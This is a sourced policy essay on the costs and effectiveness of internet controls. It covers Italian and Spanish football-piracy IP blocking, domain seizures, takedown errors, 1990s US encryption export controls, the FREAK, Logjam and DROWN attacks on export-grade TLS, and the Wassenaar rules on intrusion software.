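|---|---|---|---|
| What is blocked | Addresses | Addresses and names | Names |
| How long | Mostly during matches | Indefinitely, unless lifted | Until the season ends |
| How outsiders learned what was blocked | OONI tested connections | A leaked list | Google's notices to a public database |
| Main error found | Sites sharing an address | Sites sharing or inheriting an address | Expired domains left on the list |

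Mistaken blocks last longer when site owners aren't told about them. An owner in Lisbon or Tirana has no reason to suspect an Italian block aimed at football piracy, and visitors see what looks like an ordinary fault. In October 2024 Italy introduced an unblocking procedure, which requires the owner to show that no illegal activity is taking place. *Disrupting the Internet in the name of copyright*, a slide deck by the same researchers (Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, 2025), describes this as a right that owners must use within five days. If so, the deadline will usually pass before they know about the block.

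The argument for secrecy, that a public list tells pirates when to move, seems weak to me. A pirate whose viewers disappear in the middle of a match finds out at once, while a lawful site with a few Italian customers may take months. *Live-Event Blocking at Scale*, by Prado, Sommese and colleagues, recommends that AGCOM publish each block immediately after enforcing it, put time limits on blocks and make appeals easier. It goes further and argues that Italy should stop blocking addresses entirely.

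### The leagues' defence and the courts

LaLiga argues that piracy does serious damage and that gentler methods fail. It estimates that Spanish clubs lose €600–700 million a year to illegal broadcasts, although Sommese and colleagues cite an estimate from the league of about €200 million. These estimates depend on how many pirates would otherwise pay, and evidence from film and music suggests that most would not. The league says it notifies hosting and network companies before asking for a block. According to Piracy Monitor's *Spain*, a study by the accounting firm Grant Thornton found that only 11 percent of those notices led to a stream being suspended. LaLiga accuses Cloudflare of using lawful customers as a shield for pirates.

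The European Union's intellectual property office partly supports this position. In a 2023 discussion paper, which OONI summarises, the office accepted that address blocking may be the only practical option against uncooperative hosts or pirate apps that do not use domain names. It also recommended blocking only during the event and excluding addresses known to be shared. Spain's blocks have largely followed the first recommendation but have repeatedly hit shared addresses.

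LaLiga maintains that nobody has proved collateral harm. In a legal statement sent to a sports magazine, Jot Down Sport's *RECTIFICACIÓN de la Liga Nacional de Fútbol Profesional* (2026), it says the blocks cover only addresses identified through technical evidence, under judicial control, and that no owner of a domain blocked at its request has demonstrated harm. LaLiga has also questioned OONI's methods.

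The claim goes back to March 2025, when the Barcelona court refused a request from Cloudflare and RootedCON, a Spanish cybersecurity association, to annul its order. The court refused partly because the challengers had not identified or quantified any damage, or asked to present evidence of it, according to passages that LaLiga released and TorrentFreak's *Judge Confirms LaLiga's Right to Block Cloudflare in Pursuit of IPTV Pirates* reproduced. This finding concerns what the challengers filed, so it does not establish that lawful sites were unharmed. It also came more than a year before OONI's study. Few owners would find it worthwhile to hire a lawyer in Barcelona over lost weekend trade, so the harm can be large in total and still never reach a court.

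The challengers have no legal options left in Spain. On 27 November 2026 the Constitutional Court declined to hear RootedCON's appeal because it lacked "special constitutional significance", as Van der Sar reports in *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks*. The court did not rule on whether the blocks are lawful or proportionate. ADSLZone's *El Constitucional se pronuncia sobre los bloqueos de LaLiga* (2026) reports that the court also declined to hear Cloudflare's appeal. RootedCON has mentioned the European Court of Human Rights as a possible next step but has not said it will apply.

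Politicians have not stopped the blocks either. In October 2025 a committee of the Spanish Congress rejected a non-binding proposal against address blocking, a vote that LaLiga (2025) welcomed as support for its strategy. Opinion in Congress had apparently shifted by June 2026, since Bustos (2026) writes in *Tebas tiene coartada para seguir bloqueando internet durante el Mundial* that Congress now wanted to ban the blocks. The blocks still resumed with the new season, according to Camiña (2026) in *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?*.

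In September 2026, members of the US Congress introduced two rival site-blocking bills that differ on compensation for mistakes. Neither rules out address blocking. Under the DEFEND IP Act, the operator of a wrongly blocked site could ask the court to change the order but would get no compensation. Under the American Copyright Protection Act, the operator could get up to $250,000 if the rights holder caused the error. That would give rights holders a reason to check an address before they report it, which they largely lack in Italy and Spain.

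### Does live blocking reduce piracy?

The evidence for the Spanish blocks is much weaker than for the British film blocks. LaLiga, which has an obvious interest in the number, says it has reduced piracy of its matches in Spain by 40 to 60 percent. TorrentFreak's *DDoS Guard* (2025) points out that, by the league's own count, 38 percent of piracy of its content in May 2025 went through Cloudflare, so blocking enough Cloudflare addresses could in theory produce a fall of about the size LaLiga claims, but only if hardly anyone found another stream.

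The same article contrasts LaLiga's claim with a European Commission report that found "no significant improvement" in the fight against live piracy. Both can be true, because the Commission was assessing a recommendation it had made to the whole European Union in 2023, and Spain's blocks are harsher than most.

TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests* describes a traffic study from the University of Padua in Italy. Davide Maffei and Alessandro Galeazzi analysed data passing through a network node at the university, looking for steady flows that rose during matches compared with the two hours before and after. They used flows from the licensed broadcasters' delivery network as the legal baseline and treated flows from networks with addresses on the block list as suspected piracy.

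The researchers concluded that Piracy Shield had "some effectiveness" but did not estimate how much. I would not put much weight on even that conclusion. The suspected pirate traffic still peaked at match times and sometimes came close to the legal traffic in volume. The researchers did not compare it with traffic before the launch or in a country without such a system, and they complained that little information was available to them.

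Sites blocked by Piracy Shield show clear signs of evasion. Sommese and colleagues traced 6,630 blocked domain names and found that 5,259 later adopted at least one new address. Of those, 4,039 pointed to an address that was not on the block list. Nearly a quarter of the 6,630 began using IPv6, the newer kind of address, after the block, and Piracy Shield had blocked no IPv6 addresses. Websites also move for ordinary reasons, so some of this is coincidence. A new address helps only viewers whose DNS service does not block the domain name.

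Viewers can get around a block with a VPN, so in February 2026 LaLiga and Telefónica obtained orders requiring NordVPN and Proton VPN to block 16 sites. Italy had already extended its rules to VPN and DNS providers in 2024. Each extension affects another general-purpose service that most users rely on for things other than watching football.

None of this work measures subscriptions, which the leagues want to increase. Blocking live streams could plausibly work better than blocking films, because a fan who spends the first half looking for a stream misses that part of the match, whereas a film viewer can still watch the whole film. Nobody has tested this properly, though the leagues and their broadcasters have the subscriber data to do it.

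### Earlier seizures and takedown notices

Lawful users lost access to their own files well before the football blocks. When the US government shut down Megaupload in 2012, the service had 66.6 million registered users, of whom 5.86 million had ever uploaded a file, according to the indictment. In *Holiday Pictures or Blockbuster Movies?*, Lauinger and colleagues (2013) judged 31 percent of a sample of Megaupload's files to be infringing and 4.3 percent to be clearly lawful, and could not classify the rest. The 4.3 percent alone implies that the service held more than 10 million lawful files.

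Kyle Goodwin, who filmed school sports in Ohio for a living, had stored his videos on Megaupload, and his own hard drive had failed just before the raid. He asked a federal court for his files in 2012 and was still asking in 2017. In the meantime, a Dutch hosting company had wiped 630 of the servers. Megaupload users could lose their files permanently, whereas sites caught in the football blocks came back when the blocks ended.

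In February 2011, US officials seized the domain mooo.com in an operation against images of child abuse, not copyright infringement. They were apparently unaware that it belonged to a free service that let anyone create a site under a name ending in mooo.com. About 84,000 such sites went down. Visitors saw a government banner about child pornography, so for a few days the owners of blogs and small businesses appeared to be suspects in a child pornography case. The mistake was the same as in Spain, since the officials treated a shared name as if it had a single user.

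Errors in automated takedown notices are smaller but far more numerous. Under US copyright law, a search engine or host avoids liability for material if it removes it promptly after a complaint, so complying is the safe choice. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample from 108 million removal requests made over six months, nearly all of them to Google's search engine. In 4.2 percent of the sample, the material did not match the work the sender claimed to own, which implies about 4.5 million mistaken requests in the full set. Including requests that raised other doubts, such as a possible fair-use defence or an unclear description, 28.4 percent were questionable.

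The 4.2 percent is the safer figure to use, because a questionable request may still be justified. Google helped fund the research and has an interest in showing that notices are unreliable, but a rate of about 4 percent is not scandalous for an automated system, and most of the requests were probably correct. The innocent share is much lower than in the earlier example of a company checking all its customers, because senders search for infringing copies and do not test the whole web. Across 108 million requests, a fairly accurate system still made millions of mistakes, and no one would correct a mistake until the person affected noticed and objected.

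## What did export controls on encryption cost, and did they work?

Unlike a site block, the American export controls on encryption kept harming lawful users long after they ended. In the 1990s they cost software companies foreign sales and left many people, including Americans, with deliberately weak protection. In 2015 and 2016, about fifteen years after the government dropped the limits, researchers found that much of the web still supported the weakened encryption and that attackers could use it to read supposedly secure connections.

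### What the government wanted

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s it was mostly a military technology, and the United States controlled its export much as it did that of weapons. The controls were meant to protect signals intelligence, the interception of foreign communications, which is mainly the job of the National Security Agency (NSA).

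The fullest account from the time is *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study that Congress requested. According to the study, the government wanted to delay the spread and use of strong encryption around the world. It also wanted to monitor and influence what companies were developing, and exporters had to show officials their products to get permission. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would lose access to more and more communications in the long run. It would therefore be unfair to call the controls a failure just because a determined foreigner could get strong encryption.

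The NSA had good reason to worry more about widespread use of encryption than about a few careful spies. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) explains that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to determine whether a message is worth recording. Encryption itself marks a message as interesting when few people use it, but once many do, even weak encryption makes it hard to pick out the messages that matter.

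### The munitions list and the 40-bit limit

American law divided sensitive exports between the State Department's Munitions List, which covered weapons and most encryption, and the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. The State Department had no deadline for deciding on a licence and could refuse one on very general grounds. It did not have to consider whether foreign companies already sold the same thing, and no court could review its decision. The Commerce Department had to decide within 120 days, take foreign supply into account and defend a refusal before a judge. Software companies therefore badly wanted their products on the Commerce list.

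Under a 1992 deal between the government and the software industry, a mass-market program could move to the Commerce list if it encrypted data with one of two approved ciphers, RC2 or RC4, and a key of no more than 40 bits. Many programs also used public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over an open line. Their public keys could be no longer than 512 bits. The State Department set out the conditions in a newsletter and could change them without public comment. The National Research Council found no technical analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

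The controls had exceptions. Banks could use strong encryption for financial transactions, and American companies could usually get a licence to use it in their foreign offices. Products that only checked a user's identity, without hiding any data, were exempt too.

To break a well-designed cipher, an attacker has to try possible keys until one works, which is called a brute-force search. Each bit is a one or a zero, so a key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, and every extra bit doubles the work. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) broke a 40-bit key in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second. The table shows how long the same computer would take to try every key of a given length. On average, it would find the right key in half that time.

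| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 41 bits | 2.2 trillion | 31 days |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 2,750 years |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 700,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.3 × 10^25 years |

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government used for its own sensitive but unclassified data, had a 56-bit key. That was 16 bits longer than an export-grade key, so a search took 2^16, or 65,536, times longer. A thousand of the student's computers could have tried every DES key in under three years, but they would have cost $83 million, which a large intelligence agency could afford and an ordinary criminal could not. Any fixed limit on key length also gives less protection as computers get faster. If computing speed doubles every two years, each extra bit keeps a key safe for only two more years.

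The 512-bit limit was also much weaker than it sounds, because attackers have far faster ways to break a public key than trying every value. Breaking RSA, the best-known public-key system, means factoring a large number, or finding the primes that multiply together to give it. Diffie and Landau equate a public key of about 650 bits with an ordinary key of only 64 bits.

### How a rule about exports weakened encryption at home

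Americans were free to buy and use any encryption they liked, but many got the export version anyway. Netscape, whose Navigator was then a leading web browser, sold a boxed version in American shops that supported keys of 128 bits or more. Its downloadable version had to meet the 40-bit limit because foreigners could download it too. Far more Americans used the download because it was more convenient. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace the module, but the National Research Council expected that many would not.

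American technology companies made about half their sales abroad. Writing a second, weaker version of a program for export was fairly cheap, but selling, supporting and maintaining both versions cost much more. Offering a separate strong version also made it clear to foreign customers that they were getting something worse. Many companies therefore made one product that would pass the export review and sold it everywhere. The National Research Council concluded that the controls had weakened many products available in the United States, and the FBI told the council's committee that the controls "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption there.

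Diffie and Landau go further and argue that the government came to value the controls at least as much for their effect at home as for their effect abroad. No law limited Americans' own use of encryption, and the government never seriously tried to get Congress to pass one. Whether or not the government intended this, the export controls affected domestic users, whom they did not formally cover.

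### Zimmermann, Bernstein and whether code is speech

The controls also affected individual programmers. Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypts email with much longer keys than the export rules allowed. Someone else posted it to an online discussion group that people in any country could read. Zimmermann had said nobody should download it outside the United States, but by 1993 federal investigators were looking into whether he had broken the export laws. The Justice Department closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

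The authorities did not explain why. Diffie and Landau suggest a likely reason is that MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the instructions that programmers write, as a book. Its typeface made it easy to scan the code back into a working file. The US First Amendment protects book publishing, and the government did not challenge this book. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial.

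The government drew the same line between paper and disks in another case. Philip Karn, an engineer, asked for permission to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that included printed source code. The State Department allowed the book but not the accompanying floppy disk, which held the same code. Cryptographers asked whether officials thought terrorists couldn't type. The National Research Council was more sympathetic, because typing in the code takes effort and can introduce mistakes, and a policy of delay relies on many small obstacles. Two foreign copies of PGP would have done no harm to American intelligence, but 20 million might have. Even so, the committee thought the controls looked "manifestly ridiculous" when officials pushed them this far.

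Karn sued, and a federal court in Washington dismissed the case in March 1996. Daniel Bernstein, who had sued in February 1995, got further. As a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, he had designed an encryption method and wanted to publish it, post a program that used it and discuss both at open meetings, all of which might have required a licence. He argued that the government was unlawfully restraining speech before anyone had heard it. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel refused to dismiss his case and held that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment.

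Bernstein went on to win in the district court and then, in 1999, before three judges of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. The appeals court withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000 and persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide. The case therefore produced no binding appeal ruling on whether the government may require a licence to publish encryption code, though the 1999 decision is often remembered as the one that made code protected speech. The Supreme Court never considered the question.

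Few researchers faced an investigation or went to court, but many more had reason to be careful. The National Research Council found that people were often unsure whether they could legally teach a cryptography course to foreign graduate students, or even discuss the subject with a foreigner in the room. Officials rarely enforced these parts of the rules. According to Diffie and Landau, most researchers ignored the law, so the chilling effect on them may have been modest.

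### What the controls cost industry and its customers

Industry groups produced very different estimates of the commercial damage:

| Source | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association, citing a survey by the National Computer Security Association | $160 million in 1993 | Total known losses |
| Business Software Alliance | $6–9 billion in 1993 | Company revenue "at risk" |
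| Computer Systems Policy Project | $3–6 billion in 2000 | Possible revenue exposure on encryption products |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | $30–60 billion in 2000 | Possible revenue exposure on the computer systems sold with them |

The highest figure is 375 times the lowest. All of these groups represented or worked closely with companies that wanted looser rules, but bias explains only part of the gap. The survey added up losses that companies reported had already happened, while the larger figures covered all the sales that the controls might affect, even if companies might lose very few of them.

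Nobody could properly measure the sales lost to export controls. If a foreign bank bought its software from a German company without asking any American company for a bid, it may have wanted to avoid American export paperwork, or the German product may have been cheaper. It is also unclear how much of a lost sale to attribute to the controls. People buy a spreadsheet program to work with numbers, but if a customer insists on strong encryption and the seller can't export it, the seller loses the price of the whole program.

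The National Research Council couldn't determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It settled on a minimum of a few hundred million dollars a year and expected that to grow quickly. This is the most credible of the estimates, but like the others it measures the market the controls affected rather than the amount companies lost. American companies sold about $193 billion of computers, software and related services in 1993, so the minimum was well under 1 percent of the industry's sales.

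Some of the costs would not have appeared in sales figures at all:

- A multinational company with offices in China suffered a break-in in which the intruders apparently copied its computer files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made it hard to install there because a Chinese company owned the site.
- An American bank wanted encryption for its own branch in China. The State Department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss company got the contract.
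- Many websites that distributed Kerberos, a free program for checking users' identities, removed all of its encryption code to be safe. This disabled the identity checks too, although the rules exempted products that did nothing else.
- Americans who took encryption software abroad on a laptop needed a temporary export licence. Officials agreed in February 1994 that this was pointless and took two years to change it.

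Small companies had the most trouble because they had no lawyers to interpret the rules, and they were the most likely to leave encryption out. Officials could refuse a licence for secret reasons, so companies often didn't know what to change. Some companies would criticise the system to the National Research Council only in confidence, because they feared the government would treat their next application less favourably.

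The two sides also disagreed about delays. The NSA said it usually decided within a few weeks of receiving a formal application, while companies complained of much longer waits. Both were right, because companies also counted the time they spent negotiating changes to a product before applying. Approval rates also left out what happened before a formal application. The government approved nearly all applications, but companies rarely submitted one after officials had told them informally that it would fail.

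### Foreign products and foreign competition

If foreign companies could supply the same encryption, the controls would mostly move business abroad. To test whether they could, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, updated an earlier survey by posting a call for information on specialist mailing lists, reading trade magazines and searching the web. By May 1999 they had identified 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES. Britain made the most products, followed by Germany and Canada.

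Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that lobbied for looser controls, helped pay for the study. Two of its five authors worked for Network Associates, an American security-software company. There is little reason to think the authors invented products, and a search of this kind would miss some that existed. But the count shows only that foreign encryption was available, not how many people used it. It also doesn't show that American controls caused the growth, because the internet was increasing demand for encryption everywhere.

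The quality of these products also varied. The National Research Council reviewed brochures and manuals from the earlier survey and found some alarming designs. One British product accepted single-character keys. A Danish product used DES but built each key from eight typed characters. If a user typed only lower-case letters, there were 26^8, or about 209 billion, possible keys, fewer than in the 40-bit products that Americans could export. The council had no reason to believe that similar American products were better on average, and Hoffman and colleagues judged the two groups comparable.

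The clearest example of lost business involves Brokat, a German company. Hoffman and colleagues reproduce a 1998 report by a US government advisory subcommittee, which found that Brokat had entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within about four years it had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in no more than 10 percent of its revenue, so a count of lost encryption sales would have missed most of the business that the controls helped Brokat win.

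### Did the controls delay strong encryption?

The evidence that export controls on encryption worked is better than their critics often admit. Diffie and Landau conclude that the United States used the controls for fifty years to prevent the widespread use of encryption, and that the policy succeeded for forty of them. Their views and their employer gave them little reason to exaggerate that success. Diffie was one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, and both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that stood to gain from freer exports.

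The National Research Council agreed that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide. American companies made more than half the world's information technology sales, and the controls clearly limited what they could sell abroad. Foreign companies had not filled the gap, because most of their products were separate security programs. Most people will not install and learn a separate program to protect their email, but they will use encryption built into their browser or word processor. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, published in January 1996, found no general-purpose software with built-in encryption from any foreign manufacturer. Those agencies ran the controls, so they had an interest in that finding, but Hoffman and colleagues' long list of specialised products doesn't contradict it.

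The length of the delay is much harder to estimate. Few people used encryption in the United States either, where they could legally buy it, so lack of interest must explain part of the low use abroad. Comparing use in the United States with use elsewhere would help separate the two causes, but it would understate the effect of the controls, because they had also weakened the products that Americans bought. The controls' long period of success also looks less impressive because hardly any civilians wanted encryption for most of it, which made the controls easy to sustain.

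The benefit to intelligence is even less certain. Major foreign powers developed their own encryption, some of it practically unbreakable, so the controls did little to expose their most sensitive messages. The controls probably helped most with people and organisations that used ordinary commercial software and gave little thought to security, whose messages can still be valuable intelligence. Estimating how much the NSA learned this way would require classified records.

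The controls probably delayed encryption in mass-market products by several years during the 1990s, which was a success by the government's own standard. They also delayed it for businesses and individuals who wanted to protect themselves from thieves and foreign spies, because the controls could not slow encryption only for the NSA's targets.

### How the rules were relaxed in 1996 and 2000

The National Research Council recommended encouraging the wide use of encryption and letting companies export DES easily. Thirteen of its sixteen committee members had received security clearances and many were former officials, which made the advice harder to dismiss. The Clinton administration was reluctant to follow it and still hoped to keep access to encrypted messages through "key recovery", in which someone other than the user can retrieve a copy of the key. An earlier version, the Clipper system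 of 1993, had left copies of the keys with government agencies and attracted few users.

In late 1996 the administration took most commercial encryption off the Munitions List and put it under the Commerce Department. It also let companies export 56-bit products during 1997 and 1998 if they promised to develop key recovery. Diffie and Landau note that the State Department's licensing staff moved to Commerce too, so exporters doubted that much would change. In September 1998 the government made 56-bit exports easier for everyone, but by then customers had come to expect 128 bits.

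Several things then forced a larger retreat. The internet had made encryption commercially important. Loose groups of programmers in many countries were writing open-source software, which anyone can read and change, and a licensing system designed for identifiable manufacturers could not control them. The armed forces wanted to buy cheaper commercial software and needed it to be secure. In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls passed all five House committees with authority over it. Before the full House could vote, the administration announced it would make similar changes itself, which let it keep the power to change the rules again.

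The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000 and largely stopped using key length to decide what companies could export. The Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) summarised the policy in its *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). Officials would review products before sale, exporters would report some sales afterwards, and strong encryption would still need a licence for export to foreign governments, military organisations or countries of concern.

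Most consumer products needed only a single review. If the government had not replied within 30 days, the company could export. Anyone who published open-source encryption code online had to notify the government but did not have to wait for permission. In July 2000, after the European Union removed controls on exports among its members and close partners, the United States stopped requiring licences for exports to the EU and several other allies.

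The controls never disappeared completely. In 2005 Diffie and Landau described the remaining rules as a clever compromise between business and intelligence, because they freed products for individuals and small companies but restricted equipment for national communications networks. But the amendments alone ran to about a dozen pages, in regulations of several hundred, and the government could extend its reviews for vague reasons. Open-source programmers also had to give notice, a requirement that Diffie and Landau thought might be unconstitutional and saw little point in, since intelligence agencies presumably watch the web anyway. The United States also kept coordinating its encryption controls with other countries through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group that later added hacking tools to its list.

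### FREAK, Logjam and DROWN

Relaxing the rules in 2000 did not remove export-grade encryption from software that already supported it. When a browser opens a web page whose address begins with "https", it uses a protocol called TLS, originally called SSL. The browser sends the server a list of the encryption methods it can use, and the server chooses one. TLS 1.0 included several deliberately weak methods to satisfy the American rules. The next version dropped them, but many servers kept accepting them so that old programs would still work.

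In 2015, Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues disclosed an attack called FREAK, which could force a modern browser and a modern server to use export encryption. Continued support for export encryption had seemed fairly harmless, because the two should always choose something stronger. They describe the attack in *A Messy State of the Union* (2017). The attacker has to control part of the network between the two sides, as the owner of a malicious Wi-Fi hotspot does. When the browser requests ordinary RSA encryption, the attacker changes the request to the export version, and the server sends back a 512-bit key. The browser should reject this key because it didn't request one, but some browsers accepted it because of a mistake in the code that checks the order of messages. The attacker then factors the key and can impersonate the server.

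*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) reports that factoring a 512-bit RSA key took about four days on one server with 36 processor cores. An attacker could therefore use FREAK against any server that kept the same export key for longer than that. Software makers fixed the browser mistake after the researchers reported it.

Adrian and colleagues also discovered Logjam, an attack that works even if the browser contains no mistake. It targets Diffie-Hellman key exchange, another way for two computers to agree on a secret key, using a large prime number that both know. The attacker again changes the browser's request to ask for the export version, so the server sends a 512-bit prime. The server signs its message, but the signed part doesn't include whether this is the export version or the normal one, so the attacker can relabel it as normal without the browser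 being able to tell.

Most of the work needed to break a Diffie-Hellman exchange depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do it once and reuse it for every connection that uses that prime. In early 2015, 8.4 percent of secure sites among the million most popular domains were vulnerable, as were 3.4 percent of all secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates. Two primes accounted for 92 percent of the vulnerable popular sites. Researchers spent a week on calculations for each of the two, using thousands of processor cores for part of the time, and could then break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Browser makers responded by rejecting short primes.

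A year later, *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) described an attack that exposed many more servers. The attack exploits SSLv2, a 1990s protocol that modern browsers no longer use but that about 17 percent of secure web servers still supported. Other servers were vulnerable because they shared an RSA key with a machine that supported it, such as the company's mail server. In total, the attack threatened 33 percent of secure web servers, and 22 percent of those with trusted certificates.

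The attacker records about 1,000 modern connections, then makes about 40,000 connections to the old server and sends it altered versions of the recorded messages. When the server can decrypt one, it replies using a key based on the result. In export mode, only 40 bits of that key are secret, so the attacker can find them by brute force and learn part of the decrypted message. After enough rounds, the attacker can read one of the 1,000 recorded connections, which may contain a password.

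The whole attack took under eight hours and cost $440 in rented computing power. It required about 2^50 encryption operations, equivalent to trying every 40-bit key 1,024 times. At that rate, a complete search for one export-grade key cost about 43 cents in 2016. Twenty years earlier, the MIT student had needed an $83,000 computer and more than a week.

The figures for Logjam and DROWN describe servers that an attacker could have exploited. They don't measure how many people lost anything. The export rules were also only part of the cause. Server operators had fifteen years to turn off the old modes. A faster version of DROWN, which threatened 26 percent of secure web servers, relied on mistakes in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, instead of a large brute-force search. Some outdated encryption would have survived on servers even if the United States had never limited exports, because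 operators hesitate to cut off old customers. The rules made the problem worse because they left the weakest surviving option far weaker than anything engineers would have chosen.

Adrian and colleagues conclude that nobody should deliberately weaken cryptography. The designers of the export limits intended that only the NSA could break 512-bit keys, but the researchers did it with university computers. They needed a week of preparation, which newer software and hardware had cut to about two days by 2017. They also estimate that a government could plausibly afford the same preparation for a 1024-bit prime, twice as long as the old export limit allowed. The public record for factoring RSA numbers stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when it rose to 862 bits and, 16 days later, to 896, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

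## What did controls on hacking tools do to security researchers and spyware sellers?

The researchers who discovered FREAK, Logjam and DROWN built working attacks to prove that the flaws were real. Companies that sell spyware to governments also build working attacks, often with the same techniques. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control exports of hacking tools, hoping to restrict the spyware companies without affecting security researchers. The researchers' documented losses were much smaller than they had predicted, partly because their protests got the rule changed. But there is little sign that the spyware trade shrank.

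### What the 2013 rule covered

After the Arab Spring uprisings, it emerged that European and North American companies had supplied surveillance technology to security agencies in countries such as Libya and Bahrain. One of the best-known products was FinFisher, spyware from the British-German company Gamma. According to Just Security, a law and policy website, the spyware's sellers told secret police agencies that it could exploit weaknesses in software updates to install itself unnoticed.

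Existing export controls did not cover such products. According to Maurer and Diamond's *Data, Interrupted* (2015), critics had accused France and Britain of allowing sales to authoritarian governments, and each country proposed an addition to Wassenaar's list. All 41 members agreed. Wassenaar decisions are not binding, so each member has to write them into its own law. The European Union did so at the start of 2015.

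One addition covered systems that monitor traffic on national networks. The other, which caused most of the trouble, concerned "intrusion software". This means software that someone has specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also do at least one of two things:

- extract data from a computer or phone, or change the data on it
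- change the "standard execution path" of a program so that it runs instructions from outside.

The second describes many exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software.

The rule controlled equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technical know-how for developing intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. A system that a police force used to create and command spyware therefore needed an export licence, while the spyware on a dissident's phone was exempt. According to Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, the malware itself was left out because controlling it would have made it harder for researchers and antivirus companies to exchange samples.

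### Why a bug report seemed to need a licence

Suppose a researcher in Chicago finds a flaw in a web browser made by a company in Berlin. She writes a short test program that makes the browser open the computer's calculator, which proves that an attacker could make it run other programs too. Her program has to get past a defence that shuffles the locations of data in memory. The Wassenaar text lists that defence as a protective countermeasure, so her program counts as intrusion software. She wants to send the company the program, a script that rebuilds it for different versions of the browser, and an explanation of how to write such an attack.

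| What she sends | 2013 Wassenaar wording, read literally | American rules since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Test program | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| Script that generates test programs | Licence needed | Controlled, but usually no licence needed for a company in Berlin |
| Explanation of the attack | Licence needed | Exempt as vulnerability disclosure |

The 2013 wording did not apply to information in the public domain, so she could have avoided the licence by publishing everything. But that would have told attackers about the flaw before the company could fix it.

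*Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) argued that the definition also covered much ordinary software. Microsoft's Detours library intercepts running programs and changes what they do next. Engineers use it to patch security holes, monitor software and find faults. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by changing the way the operating system ran. The rule specifically controlled software that generates exploits, but researchers write programs that do this automatically so that engineers can tell which flaws to fix first. The rule exempted debuggers and a few other tools, but Bratus and colleagues thought a short list of exemptions could not cover so many techniques.

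They proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, which roughly means software that sends out other people's data without their informed permission. This better describes what the drafters wanted to stop, because spyware has to send data to whoever is spying, while the Chicago researcher's test program does not. However, the definition would cover tools for copying what is on a phone but not tools for breaking into it, and a company could still sell the two separately.

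The officials and technical experts behind the 2013 text replied that they had never meant to catch exploits, vulnerability reports or research. They told Privacy International that a product was covered only if it was "specially designed" to create, deliver or command intrusion software, not if it was merely useful for those purposes. Privacy International, which had campaigned for controls on surveillance exports, found this somewhat reassuring but still did not know how the rule would treat commercial products for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its network.

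Just Security accepted that the drafters meant well but thought the text did not do what they intended. It asked how a line of code that installs a researcher's test program differs from one that installs FinFisher. Most countries also had not defined "specially designed".

The drafters' reply works fairly well for exploits but badly for the researcher's explanation, because the control on know-how applied directly to intrusion software. Researchers also could not safely rely on what officials said they had meant, since a prosecutor would start from the text.

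### How the American rule changed between 2015 and 2022

The United States usually adopts Wassenaar changes in about six months. This time BIS, the export-control bureau, took until May 2015 to publish even a proposal. The proposal would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, and BIS would have refused some applications by default. It specifically mentioned zero-day exploits, which use flaws still unknown to the software's maker. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) point out in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* that it also named penetration-testing products and treated proprietary research on vulnerabilities as controlled technology.

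BIS received almost 300 comments, including objections from Google, Cisco, Symantec, civil liberties groups and individual researchers. *Information Security Controls* (2021), which BIS published in the Federal Register, summarised commenters' complaints that the wording was too broad and technically inaccurate, that the proposal would impose a heavy licensing burden on legitimate business, and that the control on know-how could cripple research. BIS tried to clarify the proposal by answering 32 frequently asked questions, but the answers drew more objections, and BIS withdrew the proposal in July.

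In March 2016 the Commerce Secretary, Penny Pritzker, told industry groups that the United States would not adopt the intrusion software controls and would ask Wassenaar to delete them. Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin (2019), in *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*, describe what it got instead. The other members kept the controls but agreed to three changes in December 2017:

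- They exempted know-how that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.
- They narrowed the controls on equipment and software to "command and control" systems.
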